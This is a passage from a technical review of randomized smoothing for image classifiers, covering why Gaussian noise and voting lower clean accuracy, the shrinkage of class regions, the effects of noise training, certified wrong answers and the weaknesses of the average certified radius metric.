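where the sum runs over the other training images x′. On the right is the weight of x*'s own vote, scaled to 1. Every term on the left grows towards 1 as σ rises, so with two or more other images the sum eventually passes 1 and they outvote x*. Above some noise level, then, a classifier of this kind can no longer fit every possible labelling of the training set. This does no harm if the true labelling is still among those it can fit.

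The theorem probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on real photographs. If all 49,999 other CIFAR-10 training images were equally far from x*, they would outweigh it only if that distance were at most 0.56 at σ = 0.12, or 4.7 at σ = 1.0. Two random CIFAR-10 images are typically about 16 apart. Apart from near-duplicates, the training images are too far apart for this effect at the noise levels in use, yet accuracy has already dropped at σ = 0.12.

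### Noise inside the network

The best-known report of a gain in clean accuracy comes from Wang and colleagues. They added Gaussian noise after each block of a residual network rather than to the image, scaled the noise to the spread of the block's output, and averaged the outputs of several such networks trained together. They model an image's passage through a residual network as a flow that follows a transport equation. Noise in each block adds a diffusion term to that equation, which makes the final classification change more smoothly as the input changes. They warn that more diffusion may reduce accuracy on clean data.

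On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 20-layer network classified 92.10% of test images correctly, while averaging five noisy networks raised this to 92.74%. A single noisy network, run once, already reached 92.59%, so averaging accounted for only 0.15 of the 0.64-point gain. The rest evidently came from training with noise, which discourages a network from relying on small details.

Using a deeper network was a more efficient way to gain accuracy than adding noise. A single 44-layer network without noise scored 93.22%, higher than the five noisy 20-layer networks, which together have about twice as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the ordinary 20-layer network scored 68.53%, the five noisy ones 70.22%, and the deeper network 71.48%.

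The gains were much larger when Wang and colleagues combined the noise with adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy a great deal.

| Adversarially trained 20-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| One, no noise | 75.11% |
| Two trained separately, no noise | 74.96% |
| Two trained together, no noise | 75.75% |
| One, with noise | 77.21% |
| Two trained together, with noise | 80.34% |
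| Five trained together, with noise | 82.52% |

Averaging two networks with noise gained 5 points over the ordinary network, while averaging two without noise gained almost nothing. This time the noisy networks also did better than a single deeper network, which had 44 layers and no noise and reached 78.89%. Noise and averaging together had an effect here that neither had alone, which is evidence that a noisy ensemble can raise clean accuracy.

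This result is still not evidence that a smoothed classifier's vote raises accuracy. The ensemble members have separate weights, so averaging them also cancels some of the random variation from training, which a vote from a single network can't do. The noise acts on internal values rather than pixels. Adversarial training had also already lowered the starting network's clean accuracy by 17 points, so even the best ensemble was about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary 20-layer network trained on clean images.

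### The vote as a second opinion

Jeong and Shin combine the smoothed vote with the ordinary prediction. Their "clean ensemble" takes the clean network's score for each label on the unaltered image, adds 0.9 times the logarithm of that label's vote share, and returns the label with the highest total. The vote can change the prediction when the network's top two scores are close, but it rarely does when one label is far ahead.

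The combination did not raise accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where the clean network alone was right on 98.1% and the combination on 98.0%. The combination did raise accuracy, from 93.4% to 95.0%, on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity.

Nearly all of the improvement came from five kinds of damage:

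| Damage | Clean network | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| Shot noise (as in dim light) | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Glass blur | 85.7% | 89.9% |
| Coarse pixels | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 88.5% | 91.6% |

On the other ten corruptions, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. The first five all disturb the fine detail of a picture, and they include the two on which the clean network did worst. A classifier built to cope with noise has an advantage there, but not against fog or low contrast, which change the picture on a large scale.

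This vote wasn't plain Gaussian averaging. A diffusion model removed the noise from each noisy copy before it was classified, and the system chose between two noise levels for each image. At σ = 0.25, the plain vote with a noise-trained network was right on 88.3% of the damaged images, 5 points below the clean network alone, even though the clean network's answer was used whenever the vote abstained. Jeong and Shin's result shows that a noise-resistant classifier makes some different mistakes from an ordinary one and that a weighted combination can take advantage of this, though much of the gain may come from the denoiser.

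### Averaging over crops and flips

Practitioners have long used test-time augmentation to gain accuracy. A program crops, flips or enlarges an image in several ways, classifies each version and averages the results. Its success is limited evidence for smoothing, although people sometimes cite it as support, because a cropped or mirrored photograph, unlike a noisy one, is still an ordinary photograph, and networks usually train on crops and flips.

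Shanmugam and colleagues studied which predictions this averaging changes, using four networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes. Their standard method makes 30 versions of each image by combining two flips, five crops and three zoom levels. Accuracy rose in nearly every case, but averaging also introduced many new mistakes. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong after the change.

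The mistakes came from how cropping changes a picture. Crops give more weight to small objects and to objects away from the centre, so averaging changed the prediction for a palace to "dome". If a photograph contains both a piano and a trombone, averaging may favour the one that isn't the dataset's label. Enlarging a picture hides the animal's size, a clue that helps to tell a leatherback turtle from a terrapin. Among the flowers, roses gained the most accuracy, probably because their petals look the same in any crop. Bougainvilleas lost the most, since many crops miss the small white stamen that identifies them.

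Before averaging, ResNet-50 recognised primulas and sword lilies equally well, but averaging raised its accuracy only on primulas, whose pictures vary less in texture, scale and colour. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore replaced the plain average with learned weights, which can differ by class, and raised accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

None of this tests Gaussian noise, but the same principle probably applies. Averaging over altered copies helps when the alteration preserves the evidence for the right class and hurts when it removes that evidence. Crops remove the edges of a picture, whereas Gaussian noise hides fine texture and faint contrasts throughout, so we should expect it to harm different classes.

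Averaging predictions over even mild alterations of an image can lower accuracy. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports tests on three collections of medical images with four kinds of network, using between 1 and 100 altered versions of each image. The alterations were flips, mild rotations and modest changes of colour. Accuracy fell consistently, often by a lot, and fell further with every increase in the number of versions, whichever way the program combined the predictions.

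The paper traces the losses to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages recorded during training. The altered images produce slightly different averages, so the network makes systematic errors on them that averaging over more copies can't cancel. Gaussian noise strong enough for smoothing changes an image far more than a mild rotation does, so averaging is even less likely to help a network that has never trained on such noise.

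## Why does more noise lower accuracy, and does training on noisy images prevent it?

Noise can lower a smoothed classifier's accuracy in two ways. Averaging can move a correctly placed boundary, making correct predictions near it wrong. Noise can also turn photographs into images unlike any the network has learned to recognise, so the network labels the noisy copies poorly even before averaging. In both cases the right label gets too few votes, so we can't identify the cause from accuracy alone.

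Training the base classifier f on noisy images should reduce the second problem, because the noisy images it classifies will then resemble its training data, but there is no obvious reason why it should keep boundaries in place. So one way to separate the two problems is to compare networks trained with and without noise and measure how much of the lost accuracy training with noise recovers.

### Which regions shrink

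Mohapatra and colleagues study the first problem by following the region of a single class as σ increases. They call a region bounded if a finite ball can contain it, and such a region shrinks if the smallest ball containing it gets smaller. They call a region semi-bounded if no finite ball can contain it but it lies entirely on one side of some flat plane (in a half-space). Such a region extends only so far in at least one direction, and it shrinks if averaging reduces that extent.

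With c labels, a label can't win with less than 1/c of the vote. The analysis therefore treats every point where the label's share is at least 1/c as part of the smoothed region. This makes the smoothed region look larger than it is, so if it still shrinks by this measure, the true one shrinks too. A bounded region that just fits inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions is certain to shrink once

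σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1))

For CIFAR-10, with ten labels and the ball that contains all valid images, this noise level is about 1.1. Many regions will shrink at much lower noise levels, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

With two labels, the result is much more general: any region inside a half-space shrinks, unless it is the half-space itself. To see why, take a point on the plane that bounds the half-space. Exactly half of its noisy copies land in the half-space. The region fills only part of the half-space, so its label gets less than half of the vote and loses. Beyond the plane it loses by more. (The formal theorem asks for slightly more, namely that the region fit inside a cone. A half-space with a small bite taken out of it doesn't, and its edge retreats less and less with distance from the bite.)

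With more than two labels, the cone has to be narrow enough. The angle between its axis and its side can be up to 83.2° for CIFAR-10, 76.7° for MNIST and 75.2° for ImageNet. An 83.2° cone is close to a half-space, which would be 90°, yet fewer than one in ten billion of the directions from its tip lead into it, because in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the axis. Nearly all noisy copies of a point at the tip therefore land outside the cone.

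For a 45° cone in CIFAR-10's space, the general formula guarantees that the tip retreats by at least 8.6σ. A direct calculation gives nearly 54σ, or 13.5 at σ = 0.25, because the noisy copies lie about σ√d away, mostly sideways. The boundaries that researchers have measured near photographs are far flatter than the tip of a cone, so this is an extreme case.

These theorems concern only the outer limits of a region. Pal and Sulam point out that a region that has shrunk in this sense may not lie inside the original one. A crescent, for example, loses its tips but gains part of its hollow. The theorems also don't address how many test images lie in the part that is lost, and if there are none, the shrinkage doesn't lower accuracy.

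When smoothing shrinks one class's region, the inputs it loses go to another class. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) summarise the pattern as bounded or convex regions shrinking while unbounded regions and those that curve inwards expand. Their example is a disc of points in which one class fills a very thin slice and the other fills the rest. At σ = 0.6, the smoothed classifier assigned some of the slice's points to the other class.

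The class regions together fill the whole space, so at least one is unbounded. As σ grows, the noisy copies land so far away that it hardly matters which image they started from. The vote at every image then goes to whichever label f gives most often in distant parts of the space.

### Smoothing a network that has never seen noise

To see how this affects real classes, Mohapatra and colleagues ran the vote at several noise levels on networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained without noise. The table shows the accuracy of the worst, median and best class, in per cent.

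| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10: worst / median / best | ImageNet: worst / median / best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 / 91 / 96 | 14 / 78 / 100 |
| 0.12 | 0 / 15 / 100 | 0 / 52 / 96 |
| 0.25 | 0 / 0 / 72 | 0 / 10 / 82 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 0 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 56 |

At σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero while one had 98%. We would expect this if the network gives the same label to most very noisy images. Even a score of 100% for one class isn't a success here, because a program that answered "frog" to every picture would label all the frogs correctly.

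The paper presents these results as evidence that the vote produces biased predictions even without noise augmentation. The results do show this, and they fit the theorems, since most labels' regions evidently don't extend far enough to hold the noisy copies. But the theorems take f's regions as given, whatever the reason for their shapes. A network trained only on clean photographs hasn't been trained to label noisy ones correctly, and it may have a default label for anything that looks like noise. The table therefore combines the bias from voting with the network's own errors on noisy images.

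### How much accuracy noise training recovers

Noise augmentation restores most of the accuracy at low noise levels. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so overall accuracy is the average of the ten class accuracies. For each noise level, Mohapatra and colleagues report the accuracies of the worst, third-worst, median, eighth-worst and best classes, which bound that average. The average is about 90% without noise at any stage. We can compare the averages under noise with the accuracies that Cohen and colleagues reported for networks trained at the same noise level as the vote.

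| σ | Vote, trained without noise | Vote, trained with noise | Part of the loss that noise training recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 20–32% | 83% | about nine-tenths |
| 0.25 | 7–14% | 77% | a little over four-fifths |
| 0.5 | 10–20% | 66% | about two-thirds |

This accounting is rough, because noise training may do more than make noisy images familiar. Still, training recovers a smaller share of the lost accuracy as noise increases. At σ = 0.12, unfamiliar images account for most of the loss. At σ = 0.5, about a third of the loss remains after training. At σ = 1.0, the noise-trained networks classified 47% of images correctly, so noise training would recover less than half of the loss even if a network trained without noise did no better than chance.

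The remaining accuracy is uneven across classes. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at seven noise levels and used each network's training noise level for its vote. Their mean certified radius counts the radius of every misclassified image as zero, so dividing it by the mean radius for correctly classified images gives the overall accuracy, shown in the fourth column.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | All images | Mean radius, errors as zero | Mean radius, correct images |
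|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 82% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 75% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 47% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 35% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 27% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 18% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. It then narrows, but only because accuracy on the best class also falls sharply. Cats did badly throughout the usual range. At σ = 0.12 the vote labelled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly, and at σ = 1.0 it labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly. Average accuracy over all images doesn't show these differences, and a user who looks only at certified radii could also miss them, because the radius for correctly classified images keeps growing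 as σ increases.

The network without noise already had a gap of 18 points, from 78% to 96%, so smoothing didn't create the whole gap. A class that is hard to classify in clear pictures may well lose more accuracy when the pictures are noisy, whatever the shape of its region.

Standard noise augmentation uses one noisy copy of an image each time the image comes up in training, which may give too crude an estimate of the average over the noise. To test this, Mohapatra and colleagues averaged the training loss over 10, 25 or 50 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst and best classes.

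| Noisy copies per image | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 67–94 | 55–90 | 46–84 | 22–73 |
| 10 | 76–96 | 68–92 | 51–84 | 28–74 |
| 25 | 78–96 | 65–93 | 52–81 | 27–72 |
| 50 | 68–97 | 48–84 | 0–87 | 3–64 |

Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies helped the worst class. At σ = 0.12, the lowest noise level, class accuracies with 25 copies ranged from 78% to 96%, the same range as the ordinary network without noise, so the heavier training removed all of the extra gap between the best and worst classes. At σ = 1.0 it hardly helped, and a gap of 45 points remained.

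With 50 copies, the gap widened at every noise level, and at σ = 0.5 accuracy on one class fell to zero. The paper interprets this as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise augmentation, but a training failure seems at least as likely. One fresh copy per pass already gives the right average over many passes. Extra copies only make each training step less erratic, so there is no obvious reason for the training objective to favor a different classifier with 50 copies than with 25. The gap that remains with 25 copies is better evidence that noise training has a limit.

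Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, derive a bound on the error rate of a smoothed classifier's worst class that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. They report that penalizing this eigenvalue during training improves certified accuracy for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

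### Learning from blurred data

A gap remains even after the network has learned to recognise noisy images, because noise makes the classes overlap. Noise augmentation turns each training photograph into a cloud of noisy copies with the same label, so f learns to classify a blurred version of the data. At any point z, the best f can do is return the label whose clouds are densest there.

Suppose the data form a few tight clusters, where cluster i is centred at mᵢ and holds a share wᵢ of the images. Each cluster then contributes

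wᵢ exp(−‖z − mᵢ‖²/2σ²)

to the score of its label at z, and the label with the highest total wins. Gao and colleagues use the same rule with every training image as its own cluster.

Take two clusters of different classes at a distance D from each other, one holding a share p of the data and the other 1 − p. Without noise, the natural boundary is halfway between them. With noise, the point where the two scores tie moves towards the smaller cluster by

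σ² ln(p/(1 − p)) / D

If the larger cluster holds 80% of the data and D = 1, the boundary moves by 0.09 at σ = 0.25 and by 0.35 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.6, it reaches the smaller cluster. The vote can't move this boundary back because it is flat, so noise training can cause errors that the vote alone would never cause.

The vote adds to the damage when the smaller cluster has neighbours on both sides. Put a cluster of class A at 0 with 20% of the data, and two clusters of class B at −1 and 1 with 40% each. At the centre, A's score is 0.2 and B's is 0.8 exp(−1/2σ²). B overtakes A once σ exceeds 0.60, and f then has no region for A at all. At lower noise levels, f still gives label A to points within some distance b of 0, where

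b = σ² arccosh(exp(1/2σ²)/4)

The vote share of A at 0 is then 2Φ(b/σ) − 1. The next table compares this share with that of a classifier trained on clean data, with boundaries halfway between the clusters, at −0.5 and 0.5.

| σ | Half-width of A's region after noise training | Vote share of A, with noise training | Vote share of A, boundaries halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 93% | 95% |
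| 0.4 | 0.39 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 46% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 3% | 60% |
| 0.8 | none | 0% | 47% |

With noise training, A loses the majority vote once σ exceeds 0.48, because the other two clusters narrow its region during training and most of its noisy copies then fall outside that region. Without noise training, the boundaries are halfway between clusters, and A keeps its majority until σ = 0.74. Between these two noise levels, the smoothed classifier classifies all of the data correctly without noise training, but only 80% with it.

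The training worked as intended in this example. The noise-trained f was trained to label single noisy copies, and at σ = 0.6 it labels 80% of them correctly, compared with 76% for the classifier with its boundaries halfway. But the vote is correct at an image only if the right label wins there, and the halfway boundaries are better for that because they give the right label a majority in every cluster. The noise-trained f loses that majority in the smallest cluster, in exchange for labeling about 99% of the noisy copies from the other two correctly, compared with 80% for the halfway boundaries. Mohapatra and colleagues likewise attribute the remaining shrinkage to "inconsistent learning objectives".

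The line in this example is best read as a single visual feature, because whole CIFAR-10 photographs are too far apart for ordinary noise to blur one into another. But a faint marking that distinguishes two kinds of animal may change a picture by a distance of only 1, and noise with σ = 0.6 easily blurs a difference that small.

Training on noisy images can also make a compact class's region too large. According to the paper on class gaps, a compact class tends to have many images near its boundary, so training on noisy copies expands its region more than those of other classes. This partly offsets the shrinkage caused by the vote, but at high noise levels the expansion can exceed the shrinkage.

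Mohapatra and colleagues prove that this can happen using three clusters on a line. Class 1 is a single cluster with half the data. Class 2 has most of its data in a nearby cluster on one side of class 1 and the rest in a small, distant cluster on the other side. If the small cluster is far enough away, class 1's region grows roughly in proportion to σ² and eventually covers the nearby cluster.

For example, suppose class 1 has 50% of the data, all at 0, and class 2 has 40% at −0.1 and 10% at 0.9. Noise blurs the two nearby clusters together, and f labels the whole area class 1 because class 1 has more data there. At σ = 0.2, both f and the vote mislabel the cluster at −0.1, so accuracy is 100% for class 1 and 20% for class 2. If the boundaries were halfway between the clusters, the vote at the same noise level would still label every cluster correctly.

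So the same procedure can erase a small group or let a compact class expand into its neighbour's region, depending on how the data are arranged. It is unknown which of these happens to cats and ships, because the CIFAR-10 experiments measured accuracy by class, but not how compact each class is or which way its boundaries moved.

### When does noise training help a perfect learner?

Pal and Sulam look for a general condition that determines whether noise training raises or lowers accuracy. They set the training noise α and the voting noise β separately, and consider two labels. They measure the excess risk, which is how much more often the smoothed classifier errs on unaltered inputs than the best possible ordinary classifier does. In most of the analysis they assume perfect learning, meaning that f is the best classifier for the clean data when α = 0 and for the blurred data when α > 0.

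Their most general theorem gives an upper limit on the excess risk for any data in a bounded space. It uses a ball inside each class region where the true label is reasonably certain. Training noise can remove an outer layer of a certain thickness from each ball, and the vote can remove a further layer. The rest of each ball is safe, and the limit counts everything else as a possible error. More training noise always raises this limit, which suggests that training without noise is best.

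For photographs, the limit is too loose to be useful. The vote can remove a layer as thick as the typical length of the noise, which is 13.9 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The largest ball that fits inside the space of valid CIFAR-10 images has a radius of 0.5. If the class regions lie within that space, no part of any ball remains, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier that is wrong everywhere.

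But the limit is exact for some simple data. Suppose one label's regions are balls, and the noise is uniform within a certain distance. If the balls are further apart than either the training noise or the voting noise can reach, any amount of training noise makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. Training noise shrinks each ball, the vote shrinks it again, and no other ball is close enough to make up for the loss. This example is the basis for the claim that we can't expect noise training to help without stronger assumptions about the data.

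The helpful case requires regions of the same label to be close together. Pal and Sulam explain it with two stretches of label 1 on a line, separated by a narrow gap of label 0. Suppose each stretch is 0.4 long, the gap is 0.1, and everything outside has label 0. The data are spread evenly over the 0.9 covered by the two stretches and the gap. The voting noise is uniform and reaches 0.85 in each direction, so it covers a length of 1.7.

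Without noise training, at most 0.8 of that length has label 1, which is less than half, so the vote returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on 89% of the data. Training f with uniform noise that reaches 0.15 in each direction makes it fill the gap with label 1, because at least 0.2 of the 0.3 covered by the noise around any point in the gap has label 1. f then assigns label 1 to a single region 0.9 long, which is just long enough for the vote to return 1 at every data point. The smoothed classifier is wrong only in the gap, on 11% of the data.

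If the gap were wider than 0.15, the training noise could no longer fill it, and noise training would change nothing. The effect of noise training depends on the distance between regions of the same label, which Pal and Sulam call the interference distance. They use the smallest distance between any two such regions to show that noise training hurts, and the largest to show that it can help.

During training, neighbours on both sides outvote the points in the gap, as they did the small cluster in the earlier example. Noise training lowered accuracy from 100% to 80% in that example, but here it raises accuracy from 11% to 89%, because the vote would otherwise misclassify all of the much larger class around the gap. Noise training can therefore raise average accuracy while leaving every point in a small class misclassified, which is one way a higher average can accompany a large difference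 in accuracy between classes.

In the synthetic experiments, the interference distance is known because the experimenters set it. They placed discs of radius 10 at random in a square with sides of 100, rejecting any disc whose edge would be closer than a chosen distance to the edge of another. Points inside the discs had one label, and the rest of the square had the other. With a minimum distance of 3, no amount of training noise improved the smoothed classifier, but with smaller distances, some training noise helped if the voting noise was large enough.

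They didn't measure the interference distance for real images, and they say it remains unclear how to do so efficiently. Instead they trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many levels of training noise between 0 and 1, and tested each under a range of voting noise. On CIFAR-10 they used 4,000 test images and 200 noisy copies of each. At every level of voting noise they show, the networks with the lowest error had been trained with some noise. They conclude that real images probably have a small interference distance.

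That conclusion is weak because the theory leaves out a simpler advantage of noise training. A perfect learner trained on clean data gives the right label at every point, including those where the noisy copies land, but real networks don't, as their collapse in accuracy at σ = 0.12 shows. Noise training would therefore help a real network even if its classes were far apart. Pal and Sulam themselves attribute the failure of plain smoothing to testing a network on a different kind of data from its training data.

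The theory also simplifies the blurring by averaging the true label around a point as if images were spread evenly through the space. Photographs are spread unevenly, so a network that learned perfectly from noisy photographs would give more weight to common kinds of image, as in the cluster examples. The theorems are correct about the averaged labels, but they don't necessarily describe what even an ideal network learns from clustered data.

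In the experiments, the best level of training noise wasn't always the same as the level of voting noise, although the usual practice is to make them equal. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase et al., 2024) also separates the two settings, varying the voting noise for a CIFAR-10 network whose training noise stays at 0.5. Using different levels makes sense if the two kinds of noise serve different purposes. The voting noise sets how large a radius the classifier can certify, while the training noise has to get the network used to noisy images without blurring away the differences between classes.

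## Which misclassifications does averaging leave in place?

An error of the base classifier f survives the vote if a wrong label is still the most common one among the noisy copies of the image. The margin may be wide, because f mislabels nearly everything around the image, or very narrow, because the image lies beside a nearly flat boundary. The vote also adds errors on some images that f labels correctly.

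### Errors that win the vote

Suppose f labels a photograph of a cat as "dog" and gives the same label to 95% of the photograph's noisy copies. Averaging can't correct this error, however many copies the program draws. The error may occur because the cat looks unusual or because f is biased towards some classes in general.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give an example of such a lean. They didn't take a vote. Instead, they made six mild changes to each image, one at a time, and recorded how often the label stayed the same. One change was Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, and the others included a slight blur and a 2° rotation. On small retinal scans, seven networks were right on only 57% to 66% of the images, but their labels survived 91% to 94% of the changes. (The rotation left these tiny images unaltered. For the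 other five changes alone, the figure is about 90% to 92%.)

Many of the wrong labels were therefore stable. Part of the reason is that 47% of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina), while the test set had equal numbers of all four diagnoses. Correcting for this difference removed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and their consistency. A bias toward common classes moves a whole boundary to the wrong place, and averaging f's labels around an image does not reveal the error.

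Averaging leaves errors in place beside a nearly flat boundary, where the wrong label keeps a narrow lead. Under the curvature rule, at σ = 0.25, averaging corrects an image 0.01 inside a wrong region only if the boundary's summed curvature exceeds 0.32.

Averaging can also create errors. Suppose f gives the right label only within a layer 0.2 wide. At σ = 0.25, the right label gets 31% of the vote in the middle of the layer, so the smoothed classifier g returns the wrong one. The wrong label's 69% share gives it a certified radius of 0.12, which exceeds the 0.1 distance from the middle to either face. The certificate therefore guarantees that g returns the wrong label throughout the layer, where f was right.

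### Certified wrong answers

A certificate applies equally to wrong and right labels. At σ = 0.25, the cat image that f classifies as "dog" in 95% of its noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.41, so no change smaller than that can make g return "cat".

Such certificates are common. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník et al.) divides the results of the standard CERTIFY procedure, apparently on CIFAR-10, into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. CERTIFY gives a positive radius to every label it returns, so all the wrong answers are certified. The last column is calculated from the others.

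| σ | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Share of certificates that cover a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 14.8% | 3.8% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 16.6% | 8.6% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 65.2% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 29.0% | 34% |

Between the lowest and highest noise levels, accuracy falls by 34 points, while abstentions rise by 25 and wrong answers by 9, so most of the lost accuracy comes from abstentions. Strong noise often splits the vote among several labels, and CERTIFY then abstains even if the right label leads by 45% to 20%. Súkeník and colleagues suggest estimating the runner-up label's share of the vote separately, which would recover some of these answers.

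Kalita and Singh ran a simple test of whether unstable labels reveal wrong answers, using predictions to which the network gave a probability of at least 0.9. They measured the chance that a random right prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. This chance was 0.508 for label stability, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.773 for the gap between the network's top two scores.

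They explain that a label can change only if the gap between the top two scores is small compared with how far the alteration moves the scores. Label stability therefore mostly repeats information that the gap already contains. It was more useful on attacked images, where the attack had made the network's confidence misleading. For a small attack, label stability separated clean from attacked images with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A vote share estimated from thousands of copies at σ = 0.25 is a finer measure than label stability under six mild changes, so it may separate right from wrong predictions better.

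### Counting fixes and breaks

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors the vote corrects. For that, one has to compare f and g image by image. Here is an invented example with 10,000 images:

| | g right | g wrong | g abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f right | 8,400 | 400 | 200 | 9,000 |
| f wrong | 150 | 750 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,550 | 1,150 | 300 | 10,000 |

The vote fixes 150 errors and breaks 600 correct answers, if we count an abstention as a failure. In general,

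accuracy of g = accuracy of f + (fixed − broken)/(number of images)

so accuracy falls here from 90% to 85.5%. A vote that fixed 20 errors and broke 470 correct answers would reach the same 85.5%, though it would correct hardly anything.

In the table, the vote fixes 15% of f's errors and breaks under 7% of its correct answers. It still lowers accuracy, because f has nine times as many correct answers as errors. To keep accuracy unchanged, the vote would have to fix errors at nine times the rate it breaks correct answers. If f were right on 98.1% of images, like Jeong and Shin's clean CIFAR-10 network, that multiple would have to be about 52.

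Researchers usually choose adversarial examples for a test because f gets them wrong, so there are no correct answers to lose and the vote cannot lower accuracy on that test. The same vote can therefore correct most adversarial examples of some kind and still lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

When a study reports only the two accuracies, we can still bound how many errors the vote fixed and how many correct answers it broke. Jeong and Shin's vote at σ = 0.25 was right on 87.0% of images, 11.1 points below the clean network. The clean network got 1.9% of images wrong, so the vote fixed at most 1.9% and broke between 11.1% and 13.0%. Some of these changes come from training on noisy images, since the vote used a different network. Cao and Gong's vote left CIFAR-10 accuracy unchanged at 90.1%, so it fixed about as many answers as it broke, which could be anywhere from 0 to 990 out of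 10,000.

No published study seems to report both how many errors Gaussian smoothing corrects and how many it introduces, although both counts would be easy to compute from the predictions of the original classifier f and the smoothed classifier g. The closest evidence comes from Shanmugam and colleagues, who counted both for averaging over crops and flips. They remark that earlier work on such averaging typically examined only the net improvement.

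In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022), using a single altered copy of a text broke more correct predictions than it fixed wrong ones, but averaging over several copies fixed more than it broke. The paper's hypothesis is that when an alteration fixes an error, several copies tend to get the same right label, whereas the harmful changes are more random and cancel out. But Gaussian noise can give most copies of an image the same wrong label, in which case averaging leaves the error in place.

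### Close votes

At the boundary of g, two labels have equal vote shares, and close to it a program needs a very large sample to tell which is ahead. With two labels and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs about

n = 2.7/(p_A − ½)²

noisy copies for an even chance of returning a label. That is about 270 copies for a vote share of 0.6, 27,000 for 0.51 and 2.7 million for 0.501.

When averaging corrects an error by moving a boundary, the vote is often close. Suppose that at σ = 0.25 averaging moves the boundary by 0.07, and an image lies 0.05 inside the wrong region of f. The image is then 0.02 inside the right region of g, where the right label has about 53% of the vote. So g classifies the image correctly, but PREDICT with 100 copies would return the right label less than 1% of the time and nearly always abstain otherwise. It would need about 2,700 copies for an even chance of returning that label.

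The abstention rates Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet at σ = 0.25 show how often this matters. The table adds their result for 1,000 copies to the two given earlier. The last two columns are calculated, and the final column applies to a vote between two labels.

| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Vote share needed for an even chance of an answer |
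|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% | 0.52 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies narrows the range of vote shares that usually leads to abstention to about a third of its width. Abstentions fall by roughly the same factor, as we would expect if images were spread fairly evenly over the shares near a tie. No large group of images lies exactly at the boundary, so a program can settle most close votes by drawing more copies.

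Using more noisy copies to settle the cases where PREDICT abstains doesn't help accuracy much, since most of the answers gained are wrong. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 copies loses little accuracy. On their hardware, this took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for 10,000 copies. Abstention removes some errors, but even with 100 copies, about a quarter of the answers PREDICT gave were wrong.

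### A score that rewards easy images

Researchers often compare smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, which counts every error or abstention as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that this metric has led researchers to neglect difficult images. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024 and found that seven claimed the best results based on average radius, even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

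The problem comes from the radius formula, under which correcting an error can add much less to an image's radius than raising a vote share that is already high. Raising the right label's share from 0.49 to 0.51 corrects an error but adds only 0.025σ. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27σ, about eleven times as much, without correcting anything. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.49 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues point out that going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much as going from 0 to 0.76.

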